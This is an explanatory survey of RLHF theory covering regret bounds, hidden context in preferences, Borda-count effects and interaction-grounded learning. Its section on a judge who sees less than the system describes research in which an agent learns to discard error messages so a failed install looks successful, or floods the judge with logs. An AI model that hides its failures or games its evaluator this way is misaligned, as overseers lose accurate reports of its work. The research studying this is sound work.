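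The penalty makes learning easier because it stops the learner from abandoning a good answer after one unlucky trial. The best penalised policy keeps giving every answer the reference policy gives. In the example with λ = 0.5, neither answer's probability can fall below 12% if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues show that "greedy sampling", which uses the current estimates without any bonus for uncertainty, is then enough. In each round, their algorithm takes one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, observes which one the annotator prefers, and refits the model.

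They prove that regret grows only as log T. Informally, this improves on √T because, near the maximum of a smooth function, the loss is roughly the square of the distance from the maximum. After t comparisons the estimates are off by about 1/√t, so the loss in that round is about 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T over T rounds.

The result assumes that the true preference model is among the candidates. Regret is measured against the best penalised policy, not the highest reward. The bound includes a factor of exp(1/λ), which is about 7.4 when λ = 0.5 and about 485 million when λ = 0.05. In simulations with six actions and λ = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than methods with an uncertainty bonus.

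Wu and colleagues count only the current policy's response towards regret. That makes sense if the annotators are paid, but a user of a deployed chatbot also has to read the old model's response. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training and deployment differently. In training, only the quality of the final policy matters, so the learner can request the comparison it is most uncertain about. In deployment, both responses count towards regret. The learner first rules out responses that are unlikely to be best, then shows the two remaining responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain.

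The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, taken from a language model with its last layer removed. Regret in deployment then grows roughly as d√(κT), where κ measures how uninformative the most lopsided comparison can be. κ is about 5 when rewards differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 when they can differ by 10.

In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues let each method choose 6,400 comparisons for training a reward model. Their method predicted 70.4% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 69.5% for standard fitting on randomly chosen comparisons. The larger gain was in computing time, which fell from 4,876 to 1,489 seconds.

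Lopsided comparisons are uninformative because the logistic curve flattens out at large reward differences. With a difference of 5, about seven people in 1,000 prefer the worse answer, and with a difference of 8, about one in 3,000 does. It takes thousands of comparisons to tell these two differences apart. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by pairing the answer that looks best with a rival that could plausibly be better. The exponential dependence on the size of the rewards then remains only in a part of the bound that grows as log T, so it matters less as T increases.

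### Preferences that no reward can represent

These results for rewards don't cover the population in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If each pair appears equally often in the training data, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, although the winning answer in each pair is actually preferred 67% of the time.

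Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a model that allows such circles. Each answer has a list of features φ, and the probability that the first answer wins is

P(a ≻ a′ | x) = μ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, a′)),

where μ is an increasing function such as the logistic. The matrix Θ changes sign when it is flipped across its diagonal, so swapping the answers turns a probability of p into 1 − p. With two features, one such matrix makes the score equal to the sine of the angle from the first answer to the second. If three answers lie 120 degrees apart on a circle, each beats the next about 70% of the time.

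The goal is then a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat once the penalty is applied to both. Wu and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret for general preferences with the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues prove that regret can grow as slowly as (log T)² with any strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. They assume that the features of the available answers vary enough to reveal all of Θ.

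An equilibrium avoids the contradiction but doesn't give every user a good answer. In the example, showing A, B and C equally often gives each user their favourite only a third of the time. Knowing each user's group would raise this to 100%.

### Are comparisons better than ratings?

The usual argument for comparisons is that people make them more accurately. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, ask whether comparisons have an advantage in theory as well. They model a rating as

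ỹ = h(r(x, a), ε),

where ε is random noise and h is an unknown function. The average rating, h̄(r), must rise whenever the true reward rises. Bias can therefore stretch or squeeze the scale, but it can't put a worse answer above a better one on average. This excludes the preference for long answers that reversed the ranking in the previous section.

In their main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an answer with true reward r receives an average rating of r². Answers worth 0.1 and 0 then receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0. If the noise has a constant size, telling them apart takes about 100 times as many ratings as it would without the bias, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the average ratings.

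For this example, Ji and colleagues show that the loss from learning with n ratings can shrink no faster than n^(−1/4), even when the data cover every action. With comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the loss shrinks as n^(−1/2). At these rates, halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons. If the data cover only some actions, a standard cautious algorithm for ratings can keep choosing a bad action however much data it has, unless it is given more information about the noise than the variance.

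However, this compares biased ratings with unbiased comparisons. Ji and colleagues also analyse what happens when annotators compare the distorted rewards h̄(r) instead of the true ones. For two actions, they prove that

(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25σ²,

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever σ² is at most 4, which is a lot of noise on a scale from 0 to 1. If individual ratings can't leave that scale, σ² can be taken as 1/4, and comparisons need more than 16 times as many samples.

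That figure depends on how much noise the model assumes in comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, the better answer wins at most 73% of the time. If nearly everyone can see which answer is better, real comparisons are more informative than the model implies.

Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably contain less bias and noise than ratings in practice, because comparisons have worked so well. That is a reasonable guess, but the success of RLHF could have other causes. The theorems show that the advantage of comparisons depends on how people judge, which we can learn only by measuring their ratings and comparisons.

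### Conversations and parts of a response

The bandit model fits less well when a conversation has several turns, because each response affects what the user writes next. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, study a version with several steps. The learner produces two whole sequences of states and actions, and a person says which is better. The probability depends on the difference between the total rewards,

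P(τ ≻ τ′) = Φ( Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) − Σₕ r(s′ₕ, a′ₕ) ),

where τ and τ′ are the sequences, h counts the steps and Φ is an increasing function such as the logistic.

Feng and Fu prove that regret grows as √T, but under stronger assumptions than a bandit analysis needs. The learner's set of candidate value functions must contain the true one, and applying a one-step Bellman backup to any candidate must give another function in the set. Their setup also requires two sequences from the same starting point, which for a chatbot would mean starting the same conversation twice with a user who doesn't remember the first time.

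One bit of feedback comparing two five-turn conversations also gives little information about any single turn, because the losing conversation may have had four excellent responses and one bad one. Sekhari and colleagues avoid this in their multi-step version by asking an expert to compare two actions at each step. The expert has to judge how well things would go if the expert took over after each action, which is much harder than judging whether a response reads well.

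Assigning credit is also difficult within a single response. If an annotator rejects four paragraphs about rice because of one wrong number, the label applies to all four. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer could treat each token as a separate action and the text so far as the state, but the annotator would still give only one judgement, at the end of the response.

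For this reason, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, suggest that it may be more appropriate to treat the whole response as one action. They can then use REINFORCE, a simple learning method that changes the model in the direction

(R(x, a) − b) ∇ log π(a|x),

where R is the reward minus the penalty and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. A response that does better than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely. Since log π(a|x) is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, the same factor multiplies every token's contribution, including those in the three paragraphs that were fine. Over many responses, tokens that appear in good and bad answers alike tend to receive pushes that cancel.

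Treating a response as one action also doesn't change which response is best. Much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning comes from not knowing where an action will lead, but adding a token to a text has a known result. The model can write the whole response before anyone reacts to it. This argument no longer applies once the user replies, because the model can't know in advance what the user will say.

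## Theory and dataset tests: when what shaped the judgement is hidden

The circular preferences in the previous section arose only because the learner couldn't tell three groups of users apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general model of this problem. They write the reward, or utility, that a person gets from an answer as u(a, z). Here a is everything the learner can see, including the prompt, and z is the hidden context. Each comparison has its own z, drawn at random. The person picks the answer with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The learner sees only the choice, so all it can estimate is

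P(a ≻ b) = (share of z with u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ (share of z with u(a, z) = u(b, z)).

If annotators have different tastes, the hidden variable z is the annotator's identity. If the developer told some annotators to pick the more helpful answer and others to pick the less harmful one, and then pooled the labels, z is the instruction. It can also be a fact that only the annotator knows, such as the day of the week. Carelessness fits the model too, as a z that adds a random error to each utility, so the model treats a slip of attention and a lasting moral disagreement the same way.

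### Ranking by Borda count

A reward model has to give each answer a single number, r̂(a), whatever the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats an alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

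Leaving aside a small technical term that keeps the numbers finite, the best fit satisfies

Σ_b σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = Σ_b P(a ≻ b)

for every answer a. The right side is how often a really wins, added up over its rivals, and the left side is how often the model predicts it will win. Raising r̂(a) raises the left side, so an answer that wins more often must get a higher number. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a reward model that can give any number to any answer.

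The Borda order matches the order of average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. Lapses of attention might have this effect. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) covers another favourable case, in which answer a is better than answer b in every hidden context. The pooled reward model then ranks a above b. For example, a chatbot can learn to avoid insults from users who all dislike them, even if those users disagree about how long answers should be.

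Otherwise the two orders can differ, even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of users and 0 for the rest. Answer B has a value of 3 for 90% of users and 1 for the others, and answer C has a value of 2 for everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. Most users prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C, which agrees with the averages. But A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 90% against C, an average of 65%, so the reward model ranks B first.

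The Borda order also depends on which answers the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization also follows Borda count, and gives an example with two equally common types of user. Three answers have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4. The trained policy favours the second answer, which has the highest average, when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but favours the first when the third makes up 4%. More data doesn't fix this, because the sampling changes what the method estimates.

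They found the same sensitivity in survey answers from 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then ranked the four possible replies, which ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda count ranked the third reply highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The fourth reply had the highest average reward. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed which reply Borda count ranked highest.

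### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the information, because it wastes a little of their time, and 20% gain 10, because it shows them how to pay for college. The average effect is

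0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2.

In comparisons, however, 80% of users choose the answer without the grant. The Bradley–Terry fit gives that answer a reward advantage of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A chatbot trained on this reward would tend to leave the grant out for everyone. The advantage would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000, because a comparison records which answer a user chose but not how much the user gained from it.

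The result would reverse if users reported their gains and losses as numbers. A model fitted by least squares would then predict the average, +1.2, and the chatbot would mention the grant.

The problem would be worse if the high ratings overstated the gains. If the poorer students really gained 2 but reported 10, the true average would be −0.4, but the ratings would still average +1.2. Honest ratings can cause problems too. If 5% of users would gain 30 from seeing a rival group insulted and the other 95% would lose 1, the average is +0.55, so maximizing the average favours showing the insults. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

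Comparisons limit how much one person can exaggerate, but they don't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose three users rank three options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 80%. B averages 70%. If B's two supporters pretend to like A least, A's average falls to 60% and B wins with its unchanged 70%.

### Why no method can always recover the average

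Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two answers, one of which has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one population, the other answer has a utility of 3 for half the users and −1 for the rest, so its average is +1. In a second population, it has a utility of 1 for half the users and −3 for the rest, so its average is −1. In both populations, half the users prefer each answer, so the comparisons look the same. A deterministic method must therefore give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for one of them.

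In the Bradley–Terry model, people with weak preferences change their minds more often, but this inconsistency doesn't reliably reveal how much they care. In the student-aid example, users who lose 1 from the grant information would choose it 27% of the time, and those who gain 10 would almost always choose it, so it would win 41.5% of comparisons overall. That cuts the advantage of leaving it out from 1.39 to 0.34 but doesn't reverse it. The information would also win 41.5% of comparisons if every user lost 0.34 from it, and in that case the chatbot should leave it out.

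Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how costly this can be. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β that is larger when users choose more consistently. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

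(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The bound is about 1.08 when β = 1 and 2.53 when β = 5. It gets worse as users become more consistent, because it is hard to infer how strong a preference is from a nearly certain choice.

For large β, standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, twice the lower bound. When the policy also has to stay close to a reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. A method that searches for a Nash equilibrium stays at about β/2 in both settings. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

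Comparisons can also leave out how much each prompt matters to a single person. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes two policies, one better on a first prompt and the other on a second. Two people who agree about which answer is better for each prompt will give identical comparisons, but they will want different policies if they disagree about which prompt matters more.

### Learning a spread of rewards

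Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to detect hidden context by learning a distribution of rewards for each answer. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted probability that a wins is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the better answer wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. The other version, called categorical, spreads each answer's probability over ten fixed reward values.

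The share of the variation that the visible text explains is then

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²).

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers. Half the labels indicate which answer is more helpful and honest, and half indicate which is less harmful. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for the combined data. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower r² on the combined data, as one would expect when the objective is hidden. The absolute values are less informative, since the same helpfulness labels gave 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other.

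The second test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had a safe answer and an unsafe one. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored the unsafe answer higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Unsafe answer preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
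|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, combined, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, combined, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, combined, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, combined, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious reading scores an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so an answer that is very bad according to some labels gets a low score even if its mean is high. The standard model scored the unsafe answer higher in 25.1% of pairs (47), and the cautious reading reduced this to 13.4% (25). Without the cautious reading, both new models did worse than the standard one, so the improvement comes entirely from caution.

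The conflict in the data was partly artificial. In the original dataset, most prompts in the helpfulness half were harmless, while annotators had written many prompts in the other half to provoke harmful behaviour. A reward model could therefore predict the objective from the prompt, so the context wasn't really hidden. To hide the objective, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

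The experiment also tested only reward models, all built on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. It can't show that a chatbot trained using the cautious score would be safer, because training might lead it to answers whose risk the reward model underestimates. It also doesn't show that the method would detect subtler disagreements that nobody had introduced deliberately.

Caution isn't always the right response to disagreement, either. In the student-aid example, the 1st-percentile score for mentioning the grant is −1, below the score of 0 for leaving it out, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out, just like the standard one. Caution helps when the people who object see a danger that others miss, but it does harm when most people mildly dislike something that a few badly need.

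### Recording who judged, and under what instruction

Some of this context is hidden only because nobody stored it. If the developer records which instruction each annotator followed, it can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them. If the college chatbot has each student's family income, it can mention the grant only to students who need it. The average gain is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1.2 for telling everyone. But the chatbot needs the income before it answers, and students may not want to share it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that recording the instruction isn't a complete solution either, because annotators can interpret the same instruction differently.

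Recording who gave each label makes it possible to learn individual tastes without a full reward model for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a method that learns K basic reward functions v₁, …, v_K and gives annotator n the reward

rₙ = wₙ₁v₁ + … + wₙ_K v_K.

Once the basic functions are fixed, a new annotator adds only K weights, which the system can learn from very few comparisons.

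It helps to know that two labels came from the same person, even without knowing who. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct direct preference optimization approximately. If every type of user labels every comparison, they can in theory find the best policy by training it directly, but only by using the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no such direct method can use the other comparisons, and conclude that developers who want to use all the data need separate reward models.

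Repeat labels also show what kind of disagreement there is. As Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out, an even split among anonymous annotators could mean that everyone is guessing or that two camps firmly disagree. It could also mean that nobody has a preference and the form forces a choice. They prove that

(disagreement between different people) − (disagreement of a person with themselves) = τ/2,

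where τ measures lasting differences between people. If two annotators disagree half the time, but one annotator asked twice disagrees with their own earlier answer only 10% of the time, then τ is 0.8 out of a possible 1. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference.

Each kind of disagreement has a different remedy. More labels help if the disagreement is noise, and personalisation helps if people form groups with firm, opposing preferences. If people have no preference, that is a reason to ask again or leave the question open. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. Their formula also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's tastes. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it, the disagreement will look more lasting than it is.

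Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the strength of preferences from how long people take to choose. In their model, evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together reveal the average utility, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The method avoids the impossibility theorem by using information that the theorem assumes is missing.

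They tested this on choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and $10 later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, their estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the individual preferences, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for an estimate from choices alone. Both are close to the maximum of 1, so the gain was small here. Long chatbot answers would be a harder test, because much of the response time would be spent reading.

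Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that asking people for the best of three answers can show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another, which pairwise choices can't show.

### Learning several rewards or policies

If nobody recorded who made each judgement, a developer can still try to separate the groups of judges. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley–Terry models at once, one for each assumed subpopulation, with weights that depend on the prompt.

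In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) treat every recorded comparison as a separate goal, without assuming a fixed number of groups. They look for a set of reward functions, each of which satisfies some combination of comparisons that the others don't. They prove that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden group belongs in such a set.

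To find it, they start with many random candidates and put the comparisons in random order. They discard the candidates that get the first comparison wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one is left. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, they skip that comparison. They repeat this with new orders, make small random changes to the survivors, and start again. A comparison from a minority sometimes comes early in the order, so candidates that suit the minority can survive.

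A set of whole reward functions keeps information that distributional preference learning discards. Suppose answers A and B are each worth 1 to the first of two equal groups and 0 to the second, while answer C is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. All three answers have the same distribution of rewards, half ones and half zeros, but giving A then B leaves the second group with nothing, while giving B then C gives each group 1. The discarded information makes no difference when only one answer is given, which is why Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say the problem arises in sequential tasks and not in contextual bandits.

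In a simulated maze with two doors, where each group preferred a different door, their method found a policy for each group without group labels, while a comparison method found a policy for only one group. On the jailbreak test, their set of reward functions preferred the unsafe answer in 17.6% of pairs when they averaged the scores and in 15.0% when they used the 10th percentile. Averaging worked much better than it had for distributional preference learning, but the cautious categorical model still had the lowest rate, at 13.4%. If all three figures come from the same 187 pairs, the two cautious methods differ by only three pairs.

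Even with a policy for each group, a chatbot needs a way to choose which one to use. In one of their simulations, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose each group's reward function using an extra set of that group's comparisons, 2% of the size of the training set. A new user who has given no feedback would still get a guessed policy or a compromise.

### Context that arrives after the action

Some of what shapes a judgement doesn't exist yet when the learner acts. For example, a food delivery app has information about the restaurant and the dish before someone orders, but gets the delivery time only afterwards. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) adds this later information to the dueling bandit. The learner sees features x of each option, picks two options, and then sees further features y of those two. An option's utility is a weighted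 sum of the features in x and y.

The learner can use y to interpret the feedback. If a customer prefers a mediocre pizza to good noodles that arrived an hour late, the learner can blame the delay rather than the noodles. To choose the next meal, it needs a forecast of y, so it also learns to predict y from x. The forecast makes it less likely to choose a restaurant that is often late, but not one that was late once because of a road accident.

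Oh proves that regret grows roughly as d(√T + C + D), where d is the number of features, C limits how many preference labels an adversary can flip, and D measures how late feedback arrives. The proof assumes that y equals a learnable function of x plus noise that averages to zero. This assumption matters for the college chatbot, where a student may mention money worries after reading an answer. Those worries explain the student's reaction, but knowing about them helps the chatbot with the next student only if something in that student's first question hints at similar worries.

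### When the judge sees less than the system

The judge can also lack information that the chatbot has. For example, a user may rate an answer without having read the web pages it is based on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares expected rewards under that belief. In this model, standard RLHF favours behaviour that looks good to the judge.

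In one example from Lang and colleagues, a software agent has to install a program, and the judge sees only the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the judge assumes that a log without errors probably means nothing went wrong, the agent gets more reward for hiding a failed installation than for showing it. They call this deceptive inflation. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a suspicious judge assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to prove that it did the work by printing a long log that the judge doesn't want to read. They call this overjustification.

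Suppose that what happens fully determines what the judge observes. They prove that a policy that is best only by the judge's impressions must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best only by the true reward.

A developer who knows what the judge sees and believes can include this in the reward model. In four small tests with a simulated judge, this correction led to the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never did. In the fourth test, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent has turned off error messages, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that gives a very high value to succeeding with the messages turned off fits the feedback just as well as the true one. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes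 to luck, because the feedback in that test was also ambiguous.

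## Theory: learning when the meaning of the feedback is unknown

The models so far count a preferred answer as better than a rejected one. Often, though, the meaning of the feedback isn't given in advance. A user may respond to an answer by frowning, rephrasing the question or closing the window. A rephrased question could mean that the answer missed the point, or that it was interesting enough to follow up. An ordinary bandit learner can't use these reactions until someone converts them into numerical rewards.

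Xie and colleagues call learning without that step "interaction-grounded learning". In each round, the learner observes a context x, picks one of K actions a, and receives a signal y, which could be a word, an image or a brain recording. The reward r is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not, but the learner never sees it. The goal is still to find a policy π with a high average reward V(π).

### Why the data can't settle the meaning

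Suppose 80% of users close the window after a short answer and 20% rephrase their question. After a long answer, 30% close the window and 70% rephrase. If users leave because they have what they need, short answers satisfy 80% of them and long answers 30%. If users leave because they have given up, and rephrase because they are interested, short answers satisfy 20% and long answers 70%. The two interpretations imply opposite policies, but both fit the log exactly, and a longer log would not help decide between them.

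Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) generalize the argument in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*. Every environment has a mirror image that produces the same signals with rewards of 0 and 1 swapped. They also describe a signal that only repeats the context and the action. The learner then gains no information by acting, so no method can work in every environment with such a signal. A solution therefore needs both an assumption about how signals depend on rewards and an outside fact that rules out the mirror image.

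### Learning a decoder and a policy together

Xie and colleagues (2021) assume that the feedback y depends on the context x and the action a only through the reward r. This means that a satisfied user must give the same mix of signals regardless of the question or the answer. They find this reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has personal words for approval, but not for raw brain recordings, where each signal resembles the one before. Their method also relies on knowing that random actions usually fail.

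The learner looks for a policy and a decoder ψ, a function that turns each signal into a guess between 0 and 1 about the reward. It scores each pair by how much more decoded reward the policy gets than random choice does. Under the independence assumption, this score equals

(V(π) − V(random)) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀),

where ψ₁ is the decoder's average output when the person is satisfied and ψ₀ its average output when they are not. A decoder that calls every signal a success gets a score of 0, because random choice does equally well by that standard.

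The score is positive when both factors are positive. It is also positive when both are negative, which happens when the learner has the meanings of the feedback backwards and pursues the worst policy. Suppose exactly one of ten answers satisfies each user. The best policy with the correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, and the worst policy with the reversed decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the learner picks the correct pair. If there are only two answers and one is good, both pairs score 0.5 and the learner can't choose between them.

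If random answers satisfy 70% of users, the reversed pair scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.3. This is a problem for a good chatbot because most of the answers it might try are acceptable. A developer who knows that most answers succeed could reverse the rule, but would have to learn this from a source other than the signals.

The algorithm, E2G, works as follows:

1. It chooses actions at random and records the contexts, actions and signals.
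2. It finds the policy and decoder with the highest score on these records, using propensity weights of K because each action had a probability of 1/K.
3. It follows that policy for a while, then returns to random choice for a round and repeats the calculation. The stretches between random rounds get longer.

E2G needs about 2K²/η² random rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, before it first follows a learned policy. Here η is the guaranteed margin by which the correct pair outscores the reversed one. In the example with ten answers, η is 0.8 and E2G needs about 310 rounds, but with a margin of 0.1 it would need 20,000. After that, regret grows roughly as K^(1/3) T^(2/3), divided by ψ₁ − ψ₀ for the best decoder. Simple explore-then-commit has the same growth in T, even though E2G never sees a reward.

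Xie and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. The learner guessed which digit it was shown, then received a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, without being told what either picture meant. After 60,000 examples it labelled 82.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a contextual bandit that saw the true rewards and 90.6% for supervised learning. Training sometimes drifted towards the reversed meanings, which Xie and colleagues corrected by flipping the decoder whenever it classed more than half of the signals from random actions as successes.

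Sorting the pictures into two piles would also have solved that task, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose the learner gets a picture of a 7 when it is right and any other digit, with equal chances, when it is wrong. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often. The same would happen if 3 meant success, so the learner can't identify the success digit from the pictures alone. The joint method can identify it because 7 is the only digit that a policy can make appear every time.

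*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) keeps the full independence assumption. Other researchers have tried to weaken it.

### Signals that depend on the action

People react to an answer's features, such as its length, as well as to whether it helped. A user who receives four paragraphs will probably stay on the page longer than one who receives a single line, whether or not they are satisfied. Xie and colleagues (2022) therefore let the feedback y depend on both the action a and the reward r. They assume only that y does not depend on the context once a and r are given.

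The 2021 method fails in this case. Suppose there are ten contexts and ten actions, each numbered 1 to 10, and an action is right if its number matches the context's. The signal is the action's number if the action is wrong and the next number if it is right, with 1 following 10. The best policy produces all ten signals equally often, as random choice does, so it scores 0. A policy that always picks action 1 produces the signal 1 in 90% of rounds, so with a decoder that treats 1 as approval, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

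The new method handles each action separately. Using only the rounds in which the learner took action a, it fits a predictor f(x) and a decoder ψ(y) that vary together as closely as possible, by maximising

E[f(x)ψ(y)] − E[f(x)] E[ψ(y)].

For a given action, the context and the signal can be related only through the reward. If long answers please people with homework and annoy people with quick lookups, the two groups will react differently to long answers, and the method can use that difference to separate the two kinds of reaction. If long answers pleased both groups equally often, the groups' reactions would not differ, and the method could not separate the two kinds.

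This still doesn't show which reaction means approval. The developer now needs an outside fact about each action, either that it succeeds clearly more than half the time under some known policy or that it succeeds clearly less than half the time. The method flips any decoder that contradicts this fact, then passes the decoded rewards to an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm. Once the number of logged rounds, n, is large enough to get each decoder's direction right, the loss from decoding shrinks roughly as √(K³/n).

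The main test used 271 classification datasets. The signal was simply the pair (a, r), with no indication of which part was the reward.

| | All 271 datasets | The 83 with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit with true rewards | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| 2022 method | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Always the same label | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| 2021 method | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The method needs a lot of data. A second test used signals from a simulator based on real brain scans. The signals mixed a person's perception of a displayed number with their judgement of whether it was the number they had in mind, out of three possibilities. The 2022 method found the right number 89.1% of the time with 1% noise and 64.3% with 10% noise. The 2021 method stayed at chance, about 33%.

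### Signals that differ between users

One user may write "fine" when pleased and another when fed up. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) lets the signal depend on the context, which includes the user, but not on the action once the context and reward are fixed. Users can therefore differ in how they express the same reaction, provided each user expresses it the same way for everything they are shown.

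Their learner tries to infer which action it has just taken from the context and the signal. Under the assumption, the signal can help only by carrying information about the reward. Suppose the learner chooses at random among five answers, one of which would satisfy the user. Before the user reacts, each answer has a probability of 20%. If the user is satisfied, the probability of the good answer rises to 100%. If not, the probability of each of the four bad answers rises to 25%. The learner infers a reward when the probability of the action it took more than doubles.

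This rule requires rewards to be rare under random choice. Strong dislike is rare too, so on real data a version with two reward levels sometimes pursued obviously negative reactions. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third level, so that users could be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. They also gave the learner one signal with a known meaning, such as a dislike button. The method requires only that satisfied users never press it and that dissatisfied users sometimes do.

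Maghakian and colleagues tested this on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, where the existing system used a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The three-level method got 6.7% more clicks, 2.9% more likes and 7.2% more dislikes, but all three 95% intervals included no change. These results support their statement that the two systems were equivalent, but not their claim elsewhere that the new method outperformed the existing one. Equivalent performance is still useful because the new method didn't need the hand-designed reward. The two-level version increased dislikes by 34%.

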